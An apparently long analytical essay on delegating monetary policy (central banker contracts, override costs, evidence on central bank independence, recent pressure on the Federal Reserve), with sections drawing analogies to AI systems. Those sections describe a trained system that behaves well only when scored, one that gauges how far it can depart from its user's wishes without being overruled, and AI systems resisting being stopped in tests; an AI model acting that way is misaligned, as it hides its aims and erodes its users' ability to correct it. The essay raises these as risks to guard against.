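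A conservative banker may also be the safer choice when it is unclear whether inflation will be too high or too low. In *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps*, Nakata and Schmidt (2016) study an economy in which the prospect of hitting the lower bound pulls inflation below target even in normal times. A conservative banker raises inflation towards the target in this economy, whereas Rogoff's original banker lowered it. A banker who dislikes missing the target on either side can help with both problems, while a fixed fee can help with only one.

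Contracts can also shift mistakes to areas the contract doesn't cover. When interest rates reach zero, central banks often buy many bonds, which may make a later financial crisis more likely. Persson and Tabellini show that if a central bank ignores part of that risk, holding it to an inflation target makes it buy too many bonds. They suggest adding financial stability to the bank's mandate, but acknowledge that broader goals would make the bank harder to hold accountable.

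### New Zealand's contract

New Zealand came closest to using such a contract. Under a law that took effect in February 1990, the finance minister and the central bank governor had to agree on a target and publish it. The first agreement, signed that March, set the target at 0–2% inflation. The governor alone was responsible for meeting it and could lose the job for missing it, but was otherwise free to run monetary policy.

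Walsh had shown in earlier research that the threat of dismissal can have the same effect as a fee. The threat is credible if the government can easily find another governor. But a governor who fears dismissal if inflation exceeds 2% might fight the inflation from an oil shock too hard. The agreements therefore allowed inflation to leave the range after events such as changes in import and export prices, changes in indirect taxes, natural disasters and livestock disease. These are mostly supply shocks, and Walsh's fee would have let the governor respond to them correctly without exceptions.

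Measurement soon became a problem for the contract. Walsh reports that in 1995 the central bank forecast consumer price inflation above 3%, but expected its own measure of underlying inflation to peak at 1.9%, just inside the range. He took the bank's redefinition of inflation as a sign that it could get around the accountability rules. He also notes that in surveys, expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen, which suggests that the contract alone did not convince the public.

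Persson and Tabellini suspect that central bankers care much more about their reputations than about pay and job security. In Sweden, for instance, parliament commissions outside economists to review the central bank's record over several years, and the bank's leaders then face public questioning. If reputation is the main incentive, even a contract depends on the delegate's preferences, because it only works on people who care what the reviewers think.

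### Who enforces the contract?

Suppose people have agreed wages expecting zero inflation, and there is no shock. If the government now waives the fee, the banker chooses inflation of 0.5 and society's loss that year falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the government would like to waive it. If people foresee this, they expect inflation of 1 from the start, as they would without a contract. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that contracts do not overcome the motive for time inconsistency but "merely relocate it" to the government.

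Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the objection into a formal model. The government announces a fee, people agree wages, and the government can then change the fee at a cost proportional to the square of the change. If φ measures how costly changes are, average inflation is

λk/[1 + φ(1 + λ)²]

With λ = k = φ = 1, the government announces a fee of 1.2, cuts it to 0.8 once wages are fixed, and ends up with inflation of 0.2. If φ is 10, inflation is about 0.02. Delegation therefore reduces the bias, but no finite cost eliminates it.

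Jensen's second result is more damaging to the case for delegation. It concerns a government that cares about its reputation because breaking a promise leads to one period of distrust. If the government sets policy itself, it can credibly promise zero inflation as long as its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. (This is impossible in Barro and Gordon's model for any δ below 1, but in Jensen's model extra output becomes less valuable as output approaches its goal.) With a delegate and φ = 1, the government needs a δ of at least 0.83. Delegation keeps inflation fairly low even when people distrust the government, so the government has less to lose by breaking its promise.

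One reply to these objections is that changing the institution needs to be costly only while existing wage agreements last. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a response to Jensen's paper with the same main title, quotes Persson and Tabellini making this argument. Rogoff had defended his conservative banker in much the same way.

Jensen's first result also depends on the shape of the cost. The cost rises with the square of the change, so very small changes carry almost no cost and the government always makes some change. A fixed cost, such as the embarrassment of reopening the law at all, could prevent any change. In the example, waiving the fee gains the government 0.25 whatever the shock, so any fixed cost above 0.25 would keep the contract fully in force.

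Such costs plausibly exist. Walsh mentions laws that need more than a simple majority to change and rules that force governments to announce new instructions publicly. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* describes how political institutions can slow down a renegotiation, make it less rewarding or prevent it. But publicity only helps if the contract is really public, and Obstfeld and Rogoff objected that a government could secretly compensate the banker for the penalty. Other economists have shown that delegation helps when the public can observe its terms better than it can observe policy itself, but Jensen answered that the benefit then comes from the transparency rather than the delegation.

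The banker's own reputation may help too. Rotondi finds that if the banker can build a reputation for low inflation, the cost of changing the contract has to be fairly high but need not be prohibitive. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, another reply, finds that well-chosen announcements and incentive schemes make zero inflation possible in some economies that have high discount rates and could not otherwise achieve it. This is nearly the opposite of Jensen's second result, at least for impatient governments.

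On balance, McCallum is right that something outside a contract must make the government enforce it, but the slow pace of legislation may be enough. A contract is still easier to undo than the appointment of a conservative banker, because the government can undo a contract by not collecting the fee, whereas it has to replace or overrule the banker to change policy.

### Rewards and dispositions in AI systems

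AI developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which they score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores resemble a contract, and the dispositions the system acquires resemble preferences. This is only an analogy, since the economists built their models for people and governments.

The analogy breaks down because a contract doesn't change the delegate's preferences. If the government abolished Walsh's fee, the banker would go back to creating too much inflation. Training changes the system itself, so its behaviour can persist after the scoring stops. A developer who rewards far-sighted choices is therefore using incentives to produce preferences, whereas the economists treat the two as alternatives.

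This changes McCallum's objection. After training, there may be no fee left to waive, but a developer can retrain the system and a user may be able to instruct it to behave differently. The principal's commitment then depends on who can make these changes and how easily, much as with a conservative banker.

The argument for fees when preferences are uncertain also carries over poorly to trained systems. A fee dampens the effects of a banker's unknown preferences because the banker makes each decision expecting to pay it. A reward given only during training doesn't do this once training ends. If the system's preferences turn out somewhat different from those the developer wanted, it acts on them with no fee to restrain it.

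A system might instead learn to seek high scores for their own sake. It would then behave more like a banker under contract, choosing far-sighted options when it expected someone to score them and perhaps not otherwise. The two kinds of system could behave identically throughout training, so the developer could not tell from good behaviour in training which kind it had produced. Developers could also attach rewards or penalties to a system's decisions while it is in use, but these would influence it only if training had made it care about them.

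## When should the principal be able to overrule the delegate?

Appointing a conservative central banker commits a government to nothing if it can freely overrule the banker. But if it can never do so, a large shock can do great damage, because a conservative banker lets output fall much further than society would choose. In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed an intermediate arrangement, in which the government may overrule the banker but incurs a fixed cost, c, each time it does.

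### A threat that works without being used

The government first appoints a conservative banker, with λ′ below its own λ. After people agree on wages, a shock arrives and the banker chooses an inflation rate. Finally, the government either accepts that rate or sets its own and incurs a loss of c.

Take the earlier example, in which society has λ = k = 1 and the best delegate has λ′ = 0.31, and hold expected inflation at 0.31 for now. After a shock of ε, the government would like inflation of 0.5 × (1.31 + ε), while the banker prefers about 0.24 × (1.31 + ε). The government's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred rate, so overruling the banker would gain it about

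0.07 × (1.31 + ε)²

If c = 0.5, this gain exceeds the cost only when ε is above about 1.4 or below about −4. Between those values, the banker acts freely. The range is lopsided because the government wants output above the natural level, so a bad shock moves output further from that goal and a good shock moves it closer. At ε = −1.31, the shock alone brings output to the goal, and both the government and the banker would choose zero inflation.

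Now suppose that ε = 2. Left alone, the banker would choose inflation of 0.78, but the government wants about 1.66 and would gain 0.76 by overruling. The banker can foresee this and prefers 0.95 to 1.66, so it raises inflation to 0.95, just enough to avoid being overruled. At that rate, the government would gain exactly 0.5 by overruling, no more than it would lose by doing so. Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government in this model never overrules or dismisses the banker, but the possibility changes policy when it matters most.

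If c = 0, the government gets its preferred rate after every shock. People expect this, so average inflation returns to 1 and delegation achieves nothing.

Expectations also adjust when c is positive, because people know that the banker will sometimes give way. The table accounts for this adjustment and assumes normally distributed shocks with a variance of 1. It also includes a banker who cares only about inflation.

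| Cost of overruling | Average inflation, banker with λ′ = 0.31 | Society's loss | Average inflation, banker with λ′ = 0 | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| No override possible | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.00 |

The override hardly helps when the banker is well chosen. Here it mainly protects against choosing the wrong one. With a penalty of 0.5 for overruling, a banker who cares only about inflation is almost as good as the best delegate. Even a penalty of 0.1 preserves most of the benefit of delegation.

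### When an escape clause backfires

An override is a kind of escape clause, a provision that lets the principal depart from an arrangement by accepting a known penalty. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) models a government that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue if it is willing to accept a political penalty. He warns that such clauses can leave a country worse off than a rigid rule would.

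Workers agree on wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they think devaluation is likely, they ask for higher wages to offset the higher prices it would bring. Firms then hire fewer people while the exchange rate stays fixed, so even a moderate shock can lead the government to devalue. If workers think devaluation is unlikely, wages stay lower and only a large shock makes devaluing worthwhile. Either belief can turn out to be correct, even if the political penalty for devaluing is the same.

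In one of Obstfeld's examples, the government devalues in 13.5% of periods in the better outcome and 44.6% in the worse one. On a scale where full commitment has a loss of 0, the losses are 1.90 and 2.65, compared with 2.16 for an exchange rate that can never change. The escape clause is therefore better or worse than the rigid rule depending on what people expect. A government less inclined to accommodate those expectations can still end up in a bad outcome. Another example has three outcomes, the worst of which has a loss of 3.29, compared with 1.00 for a rigid rule. The worse outcomes do harm even in periods when the government doesn't devalue, because wages and unemployment are too high throughout.

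In Lohmann's worked example, the central banker avoids this problem by giving way gradually. An extra point of expected inflation never raises actual inflation by more than half a point, so at most one level of expected inflation can prove correct. Obstfeld's government, by contrast, switches abruptly from a fixed exchange rate to full discretion. The comparison suggests that an override should allow small corrections, though Obstfeld doubts that anyone knows enough about the economy to design a more elaborate scheme of penalties.

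He also points out that the policymaker, rather than society, has to bear the cost. A cut in the policymaker's salary would work, because the money goes back to the public budget.

### Who makes overruling costly?

The models assume, without explaining why, that a government suffers a penalty for overruling the delegate. Lohmann (2003) argues that the penalty comes from an audience that notices when the government breaks its commitment and can punish it. Voters may turn against the government, unions may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad. A law that creates an independent bank gives all these groups the same standard for judging whether the government has broken its commitment.

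Audiences differ in how well they can tell a good reason for breaking a commitment from a bad one. When Germany reunified, its central bank, the Bundesbank, set interest rates to suit German conditions, and France may have had good reason to stop tying the franc to the German mark. But French voters were unlikely to follow the argument, and the government feared their reaction. The Bundesbank, by contrast, regularly missed its own money supply targets, and the small group of specialists to whom it explained why accepted its reasons. Lohmann concludes that voters can punish heavily but crudely, while experts make finer distinctions but have less power to punish.

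The ideal c would therefore be low when the principal has good reason to overrule the delegate and high otherwise. Lohmann thinks governments can only approximate this by making an institution answer to several audiences. In Germany, the regional governments paid little attention to inflation but guarded their right to appoint members of the Bundesbank's council, which made it slow and difficult for the central government to change the bank.

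### Override powers in law

Australia has an unusually detailed procedure for overruling its central bank, set out in section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, version dated March 2025). The Treasurer (the finance minister) and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they cannot, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then set the policy by order. The government must accept responsibility for the policy and, within 15 sitting days, present the order and both sides' statements to each house of Parliament. Section 11 does not require Parliament to approve the order. Outside this procedure, nobody, including the government, may direct the members of the board that sets interest rates.

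No Australian government has ever used its power to overrule the Reserve Bank, according to The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*, published on 25 November 2026. Treasurer Jim Chalmers introduced a bill that would have abolished the power, according to the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, published by the Parliament of Australia. He backed down in 2024 after opposition from other parties and former leaders of the bank. He then said he was willing to limit the power to emergencies, but the March 2025 text contains no such limit.

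The Australia Institute's *RBA Reform Bill* (2024), a think tank submission in favour of keeping the power, argued that it only makes disputes transparent and does not reduce the bank's independence. The point about transparency is sound, since having to publish both statements is a large part of what deters the government from using the power. The claim about independence is harder to accept, because in Lohmann's model a power that the government might use influences the bank even if the government never uses it.

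The argument revived on 3 November 2026, when the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026) announced a rise in its main interest rate to 4.85%. The Point, which belongs to the Australia Institute, reports that this was the fifth rise of the year, that three of the nine board members voted against it, and that unemployment had reached 4.9% in October. It attributes about a third of the increase in consumer prices since February to fuel. The institute's petition, *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, asks Parliament to reverse the November decision. The government in Lohmann's model is most tempted to intervene after shocks like this one, an oil shock that raises both prices and unemployment.

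The power's long disuse is hard to interpret. The bank may have given way whenever a government came close to using the power, governments may never have disagreed with the bank strongly enough to use it, or the political cost may be so high that nobody takes the threat seriously. In a survey of research on central bank independence, Eijffinger and de Haan find that political pressure often changes policy even where the law protects the bank. That fits the first explanation, but governments can apply pressure without a formal override, so the finding doesn't show that override clauses cause these changes.

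Britain and New Zealand have relied more on time limits. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Treasury did not use the power in the 2008 financial crisis or during the pandemic. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government give the central bank a different economic objective by a public order, for up to twelve months at a time.

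### The dilemma for AI delegates

An AI system that makes patient choices for a present-biased user raises the same problem. If the user can overrule it instantly and easily, they are well protected against its mistakes, but they will also overrule it whenever they feel impatient. If overruling is hard, the system can keep to the plan, but the user may be stuck with its mistakes. The economic models concern governments and banks, so they do not settle this, but the same reasoning shows how hard overruling should be.

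Suppose an AI assistant has booked the hour of exercise from the earlier example, which has a disutility of 6 now and a benefit of 8 next period. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the user values the exercise at −2 when the time comes, so they will cancel unless the penalty for cancelling is more than 2. Now suppose the user has a fever that the assistant doesn't know about, which raises the disutility to 20. The user then values the exercise at −16 and will cancel if the penalty is below 16. With any penalty between 2 and 16, the user makes the right choice in both cases, exercising when well and cancelling when feverish.

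The best price for cancelling this task is 4. The user then cancels only if exercising would cost more than 8, which is the cut-off in their own plan. In general, the price should be (1 − β) times the benefit, because the user ignores that part of the benefit in the moment. Walsh's fee on inflation worked the same way.

However, no single price suits every task, and the price has to rise with what is at stake. At a price of 4, the user would go through with a task that the plan rules out, with a cost of 4 and a benefit of only 2. They would also cancel a task that the plan requires, with a cost of 60 and a benefit of 80.

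A refundable deposit could achieve this. Suppose the user must deposit 8 to cancel and gets it back next period. At the moment of cancelling, this feels like a cost of 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is the right price, but the user loses nothing overall. A deposit equal to the benefit gives the right price whatever the user's β. It also comes close to meeting Obstfeld's condition, since it deters the tempted self without harming the self who made the plan. But someone has to estimate the benefit, and a wealthy user may hardly notice a deposit of money.

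### What the absence of overrides can hide

Lohmann's banker works out how much the government will tolerate and goes no further. After a large shock, the government is worse off than if it could set policy freely by exactly c, the penalty for overruling him. An AI system that could predict when its user would intervene might do the same, whether its aims were good or bad. The user would never overrule it, so its record would look perfect even though it was departing from the user's wishes as far as the penalty for overruling allowed.

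Users who cannot see what the system knows may give it even more freedom. The model in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats 2005) is based on Lohmann's. In it, the central bank sees changes in the demand for money that the government does not. When the bank does something unexpected, the government can't tell whether the bank has different aims or better information. The government also doesn't know what policy to impose instead, so it intervenes less. In one numerical example, the government accepts money growth between 0 and 2 if it sees everything the bank sees, and between about −0.9 and 4.4 if it has no information about these changes. Geraats suggests that secrecy of this kind helped Paul Volcker, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, keep Congress at a distance while he brought inflation down in the early 1980s.

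Secrecy helped in Volcker's case because the bank was pursuing a sensible aim under political pressure. A user needs to be able to overrule an AI system partly because its aims might be wrong, and opacity makes the user reluctant to do so when they can't check those aims. It would be safer for the system to show the user the basis for its decisions, and for the two to agree openly on any penalty for overruling it.

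### Ways to price an override

A waiting period deals with present bias more directly than a fee does. If the user can cancel only sessions from tomorrow onwards, they won't cancel any, because exercise still seems worthwhile a day ahead. Setting the waiting period doesn't require knowing the user's β or the size of the benefit. But the user with a fever would still have to exercise today. Waiting periods therefore suit decisions where a mistake does little harm before the user can correct it, such as how much to save each month. They would be reckless for a system that can empty a bank account or delete files in seconds.

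It helps to separate the power to stop the delegate from the power to do what the user is tempted to do. For example, an AI system that manages savings could have a stop button that freezes the money immediately and without penalty, while spending the money would require a wait. An impatient user gains nothing from freezing the account, so they have little reason to press the button unless something seems wrong. A freeze can still do harm, such as when a bill is due, and the approach fails when the user is tempted to stop, as with exercise. It also depends on being able to stop the system, and some AI systems have resisted being stopped in tests.

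If an override needs a second person's signature, someone who does not feel the temptation has to agree to it. A friend who isn't the one exercising can weigh today's effort against tomorrow's benefit more evenly, and can agree immediately that someone with a fever should stay at home. How hard it is to overrule the delegate then depends on the reason, as Lohmann recommends. However, the second person may be unreachable or may approve everything, and they also gain power over the user. That power is easier to accept if they can only delay an override, and the user can go ahead alone after the wait.

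Requiring public reasons for overruling a delegate can work for governments, as the Australian procedure is meant to. A ministry that uses an AI system to plan its spending could publish the system's recommendation alongside its reasons for rejecting it. This would embarrass ministers only if their reasons were bad. A private user has no such audience, and having to justify a personal choice in public would be too great a burden for something as minor as skipping the gym.

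Expiry dates can apply to the override or to the delegation. If an override lapses after a month, as the British order can, one impatient decision doesn't end the plan, though the user can keep renewing the override. If the delegation instead lapses every year unless the user renews it, they keep the final say and don't need a particular reason to leave. A present-biased user will usually renew, because the choices to come are still distant, while a steadily impatient one will let the delegation lapse. But a faulty delegate may stay in place until the year ends, so the user still needs a way to stop it in an emergency.

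Whatever the penalty for overruling the delegate, the principal has to set it in advance and must not be able to reduce it on the spot. McCallum's objection to contracts applies here too, and a waiting period before any change to the penalty would partly answer it. The principal may also find an easier way to avoid the penalty. A government can try to replace the people who make the decisions, as the US president did when he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. The user of an AI assistant can switch to another one, so the effective penalty for overruling the first is no greater than the trouble of switching.

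## Have independent central banks worked, and has their independence lasted?

In Rogoff's model, a country that hands monetary policy to an independent, inflation-averse central bank gets lower average inflation but wider swings in output after shocks. Economists have tested both predictions since around 1990, and some of the later studies cover more than a hundred countries. The prediction of lower inflation has held up on average, although the effect now looks smaller and less dependable than it once did. The early studies found no sign of wider swings in output.

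### The early comparisons

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4, combining political independence (freedom to pursue its goals without interference) with economic independence (freedom to use its instruments). Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand scored 1 and Spain 1.5, and they averaged about 8%. Across all 16 countries, each extra point went with roughly 1.6 percentage points less inflation. The relationship was weaker in the middle of the scale, where Belgium and Britain both scored 2 but averaged about 4% and nearly 7% respectively.

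Countries with independent banks had no weaker or more volatile growth than the others, contrary to what Rogoff's model predicts. Independent banks may aim for the natural level of output, as McCallum and Blinder suspected, and so have no reason to neglect output after a shock. Or elected governments may stimulate the economy before elections, causing swings that cancel out the difference. We can't distinguish between these explanations by comparing national averages.

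*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) extended the comparison to 72 countries, most of them developing. It scored the legal independence of each central bank on questions such as how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who decides policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Higher scores again went with lower and steadier inflation in rich countries, but the study found no relationship in developing countries.

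Their explanation was that practice often differed from the law. A governor may have a legal term of five years and still lose the job whenever the government changes. They therefore counted how often each country replaced its governor, which in Argentina was almost once a year. When they used turnover instead of the legal score, the link between independence and low inflation reappeared in developing countries.

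Turnover is a crude measure too. A governor who always does what ministers want can last for decades, and high inflation may itself cause turnover by leading a government to dismiss the governor. *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) found that it does. The result for developing countries is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though researchers still distinguish legal from actual independence.

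### Does independence cause low inflation?

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that these studies misidentified the cause of low inflation. In his account, governments grant central banks independence where powerful groups, above all in the financial sector, oppose inflation and can defend the bank against politicians. That opposition would keep inflation low under any institution.

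A hypothetical example shows how much public attitudes to inflation could distort a comparison of countries with and without independent central banks. Suppose the public strongly dislikes inflation in 10 countries and tolerates it in another 10. Inflation is 4% in the first group and 8% in the second, whether or not a country's central bank is independent. Eight countries in the first group have an independent bank, but only two in the second do. Countries with independent banks then average 4.8% inflation and the rest average 7.2%, a gap of 2.4 points, even though independence has no effect. If independence did lower inflation by 1 point, the gap would be 3.4 points, more than three times the true effect.

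The remedy is to compare countries whose publics have similar attitudes, but nobody can observe those attitudes directly. Posen used features of each country's banking and political systems to estimate how effectively the financial sector could oppose inflation. Once he took this into account, legal independence no longer helped predict inflation. De Haan and van 't Hag (1995) disputed his argument in *Variation in Central Bank Independence across Countries*. The data of the time could not settle the dispute, because there were so few rich countries to compare and the two explanations were so hard to separate.

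Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested central bank independence against several rival explanations. They found that independence mattered little, while openness to trade and a government's need for revenue mattered more. The inflation bias could explain both effects. In an open economy, policymakers gain less from surprise inflation because it weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive. A heavily indebted government gains more because inflation erodes the real value of its debt. On this account, low inflation depends mainly on how little policymakers stand to gain from surprise inflation, and less on whether the central bank is independent.

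Later researchers looked for better tests of causation. One approach uses an instrument, something that makes a country more likely to have an independent central bank but affects inflation in no other way. If inflation is lower where the instrument is present, independence must be the cause. Crowe and Meade (2008) used this method in *Central bank independence and transparency* and found that independence lowers inflation. In *Inflation and central bank independence*, Brumm (2011) found that independence and inflation affect each other, and that the negative relationship remains after accounting for this. Convincing instruments are hard to find. Strong courts, for example, may protect a central bank, but they may also lower inflation by restraining government borrowing.

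Agur (2021), in *Central bank independence and low inflation*, looked at timing and found that in rich countries reforms tend to come before falls in inflation, which do not predict later reforms. This counts against the idea that countries make their central banks independent after inflation has already fallen. It is weaker evidence against Posen's argument, because a public that turns against inflation could bring about reform first and lower inflation later. The pattern also has exceptions. In New Zealand, inflation had already dropped from more than 15% in 1987 to about 6% when the law making its central bank independent took effect in 1990.

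*Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled the results of earlier studies and found signs that those with significant results were more likely to be published, but a real effect of independence on inflation remained after correcting for this. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, similarly reports that, across the literature, most studies that deal seriously with causation still find an effect, though often a smaller one. Nagel has an obvious interest in the answer, but is open about the studies that point the other way.

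### An average that hides large differences

Most of these studies estimate a single effect for all countries. In a separate paper, *Central bank independence and inflation revisited* (2010), Klomp and de Haan let the effect differ across more than 100 countries and found it significant in only a minority. An average can hide this. If independence lowers inflation by 3 points in 30 countries and has no effect in 70, the average reduction is 0.9 points, which is not the effect in any country.

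A few decades of data from one country may be too little to detect a modest effect, so some of the countries without a significant result probably do benefit from central bank independence. But if the effect were large everywhere, more countries should have shown a significant result.

Researchers also disagree about which countries benefit. Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak (2019), in *Central bank independence and inflation*, found a significant relationship between independence and inflation only in developing economies, while Lim (2021), in *The limits of central bank independence for inflation performance*, found one only in advanced economies. The choice of period may explain part of the disagreement. By the late 1990s almost every rich country had both an independent central bank and low inflation, leaving few differences to study, so results depend heavily on how much earlier data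 a study includes.

Another possibility is that the legal scores have become less informative. Ioannidou and colleagues, in *(In)dependent central banks*, argue that since 1980 many countries have strengthened their central banks' legal independence while making the appointment of governors more political. They find that political appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation. A government that cannot dismiss a governor has more reason to choose a loyal one. Neither of the older measures would detect such appointments, since the law stays the same and a loyal governor is unlikely to be replaced.

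Nagel concludes that a central bank needs legal protection, leaders who use it, and a public that wants stable prices. He quotes Otmar Issing, the first chief economist of the European Central Bank, who wrote in 1993 that independence was necessary for price stability but by no means sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong given Belgium's record, although Belgium tied its currency to the German mark for part of that period and so relied on the discipline of Germany's independent central bank.

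### What the inflation of 2021–23 showed

For about two decades before the pandemic, inflation in rich countries was low enough that independence seemed to have solved the problem. Then inflation reached 9.1% in the US in June 2022 and 10.6% in the euro area that October. The Federal Reserve did not begin raising interest rates until March 2022, when US inflation was already around 8%, and the European Central Bank did not begin until July.

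Independence had not prevented any of this, but the theory does not imply that it would. The inflation bias concerns average inflation, and even a conservative banker lets prices rise somewhat after a bad supply shock. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The delay was a different kind of failure, because it came from the Fed's own judgements and not from political pressure. Fed officials had expected the inflation to pass, and they had announced in 2020 that they would tolerate inflation moderately above 2% for a time after it had been low. A delegate who is free from short-term temptation can still make a bad forecast, and independence means that nobody else can correct it quickly.

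Turkey shows what can happen when a government does force the decision. Its central bank had been legally independent since 2001, but President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, replaced the governor three times between July 2019 and March 2021. In late 2021 the bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Turkey had other problems, including a collapsing currency, though the rate cuts helped to cause that too. Governor turnover would have given a clear warning of the change in how the bank was run, which an index of legal independence would have missed.

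The best evidence for the independent banks is that US inflation then fell to about 3% by June 2023, with unemployment still below 4%. In the standard model, a central bank can lower inflation with little rise in unemployment when people expect it to succeed, and longer-term expectations had stayed fairly low. But energy prices were falling and supply chains were recovering at the same time, so the banks cannot take all the credit.

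The recovery was also incomplete. Pringle noted in *It's a raise against Trump* (September 2026) that US inflation had been above the Fed's target for five years. Five years of data are too few to tell whether this is bad luck or a return of the inflation bias.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The Fed's independence took decades to develop. According to Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, when Congress redesigned the system in 1935, the Fed's own chair, Marriner Eccles, wanted the president to control monetary policy. Others argued successfully for independence, and the Treasury secretary compared the Fed's proper role to the Supreme Court's. The Fed became independent in practice later, notably through a 1951 agreement with the Treasury. Kovner, who directs research at the Richmond Fed, compares independence to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so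 that he could not steer towards the sirens.

Since returning to office in 2025, President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. The law gives him no power to set them, but the Fed's seven governors vote on rates, alongside five presidents of its regional banks. The governors serve fourteen-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president who waits for terms to expire can fill only two of the seven seats in four years, but could fill seats much faster by removing governors early.

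The law allows a president to remove a Fed governor only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, whom President Biden had appointed, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies it, and no one has charged her with a crime. No president had tried to remove a governor before in the Fed's 113 years (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). The Justice Department also tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the department's subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

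On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, that courts can review the president's decision, and that the law protecting governors is constitutional. The government had argued that "cause" could include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The majority found this too lenient and Cook's definition too strict. It called for a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, but it left the exact meaning open. It also did not decide whether the allegation against Cook is true or would be sufficient cause.

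The same day, the Court ruled by six votes to three that Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and struck down her similar protection from removal. The Fed is now the only exception to the rule that the president may remove senior executive officials at will. The majority justified the exception by comparing the Fed with the national banks that Congress founded in the republic's early decades. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, said in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Rugaber, 2026) that the Fed's independence had survived but was less robust than before, because the wider principle of non-political judgement had weakened.

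The Court had noted that Trump could try again if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a three-person committee to examine the allegation. Its members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other officials he chose for their posts. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to appear and that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

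In Lohmann's model, the penalty for overruling a delegate is known, but here nobody knows what it is. The courts have made dismissal slower and more public, but a president can still hope that the next attempt will succeed. Other governors have to wonder what an investigation into their own affairs might find, and that may influence them even if Cook keeps her seat.

### How the markets and the Fed responded

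Two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, measured how investors reacted to the pressure. They collected Trump's social media posts about the Fed and selected press reports, and looked at how prices moved just before and after each one. They then used these movements in a statistical model to estimate the longer-lasting effects.

When pressure on the Federal Reserve rose, yields on US government bonds fell, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. Lower rates normally help share prices, but shares fell too. Gold rose and the dollar weakened. Market measures of expected inflation, if anything, fell slightly. Nagel takes this to mean that investors feared for the integrity of American institutions more than they feared inflation, and concludes that attacks on central banks backfire.

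That reading is plausible, but the result does not fit easily with the theory behind central bank independence. If investors had thought Trump would get his way and the inflation bias would follow, they should have expected more inflation. Perhaps they trusted the courts and the Fed to resist him, or thought a weaker economy would keep prices down. The effect of a post about the Fed is also hard to separate from the effects of the president's other news, such as on trade or war. The study gives good reason to think the pressure had economic costs, but it does not show that they came from higher expected inflation.

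The Fed's decisions are a more direct test. In May 2026 Kevin Warsh took over as chair, chosen by Trump, who wanted lower rates. Four months later, on 16 September, the Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous (Mueller 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Trump called it "a raise against Trump" and blamed politics, but he also said he stood by Warsh (Goddard 2026, *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump's Ire*). Ioannidou and colleagues find that political appointments weaken central banks on average, but evidently an appointee does not always do what the appointing politician wants.

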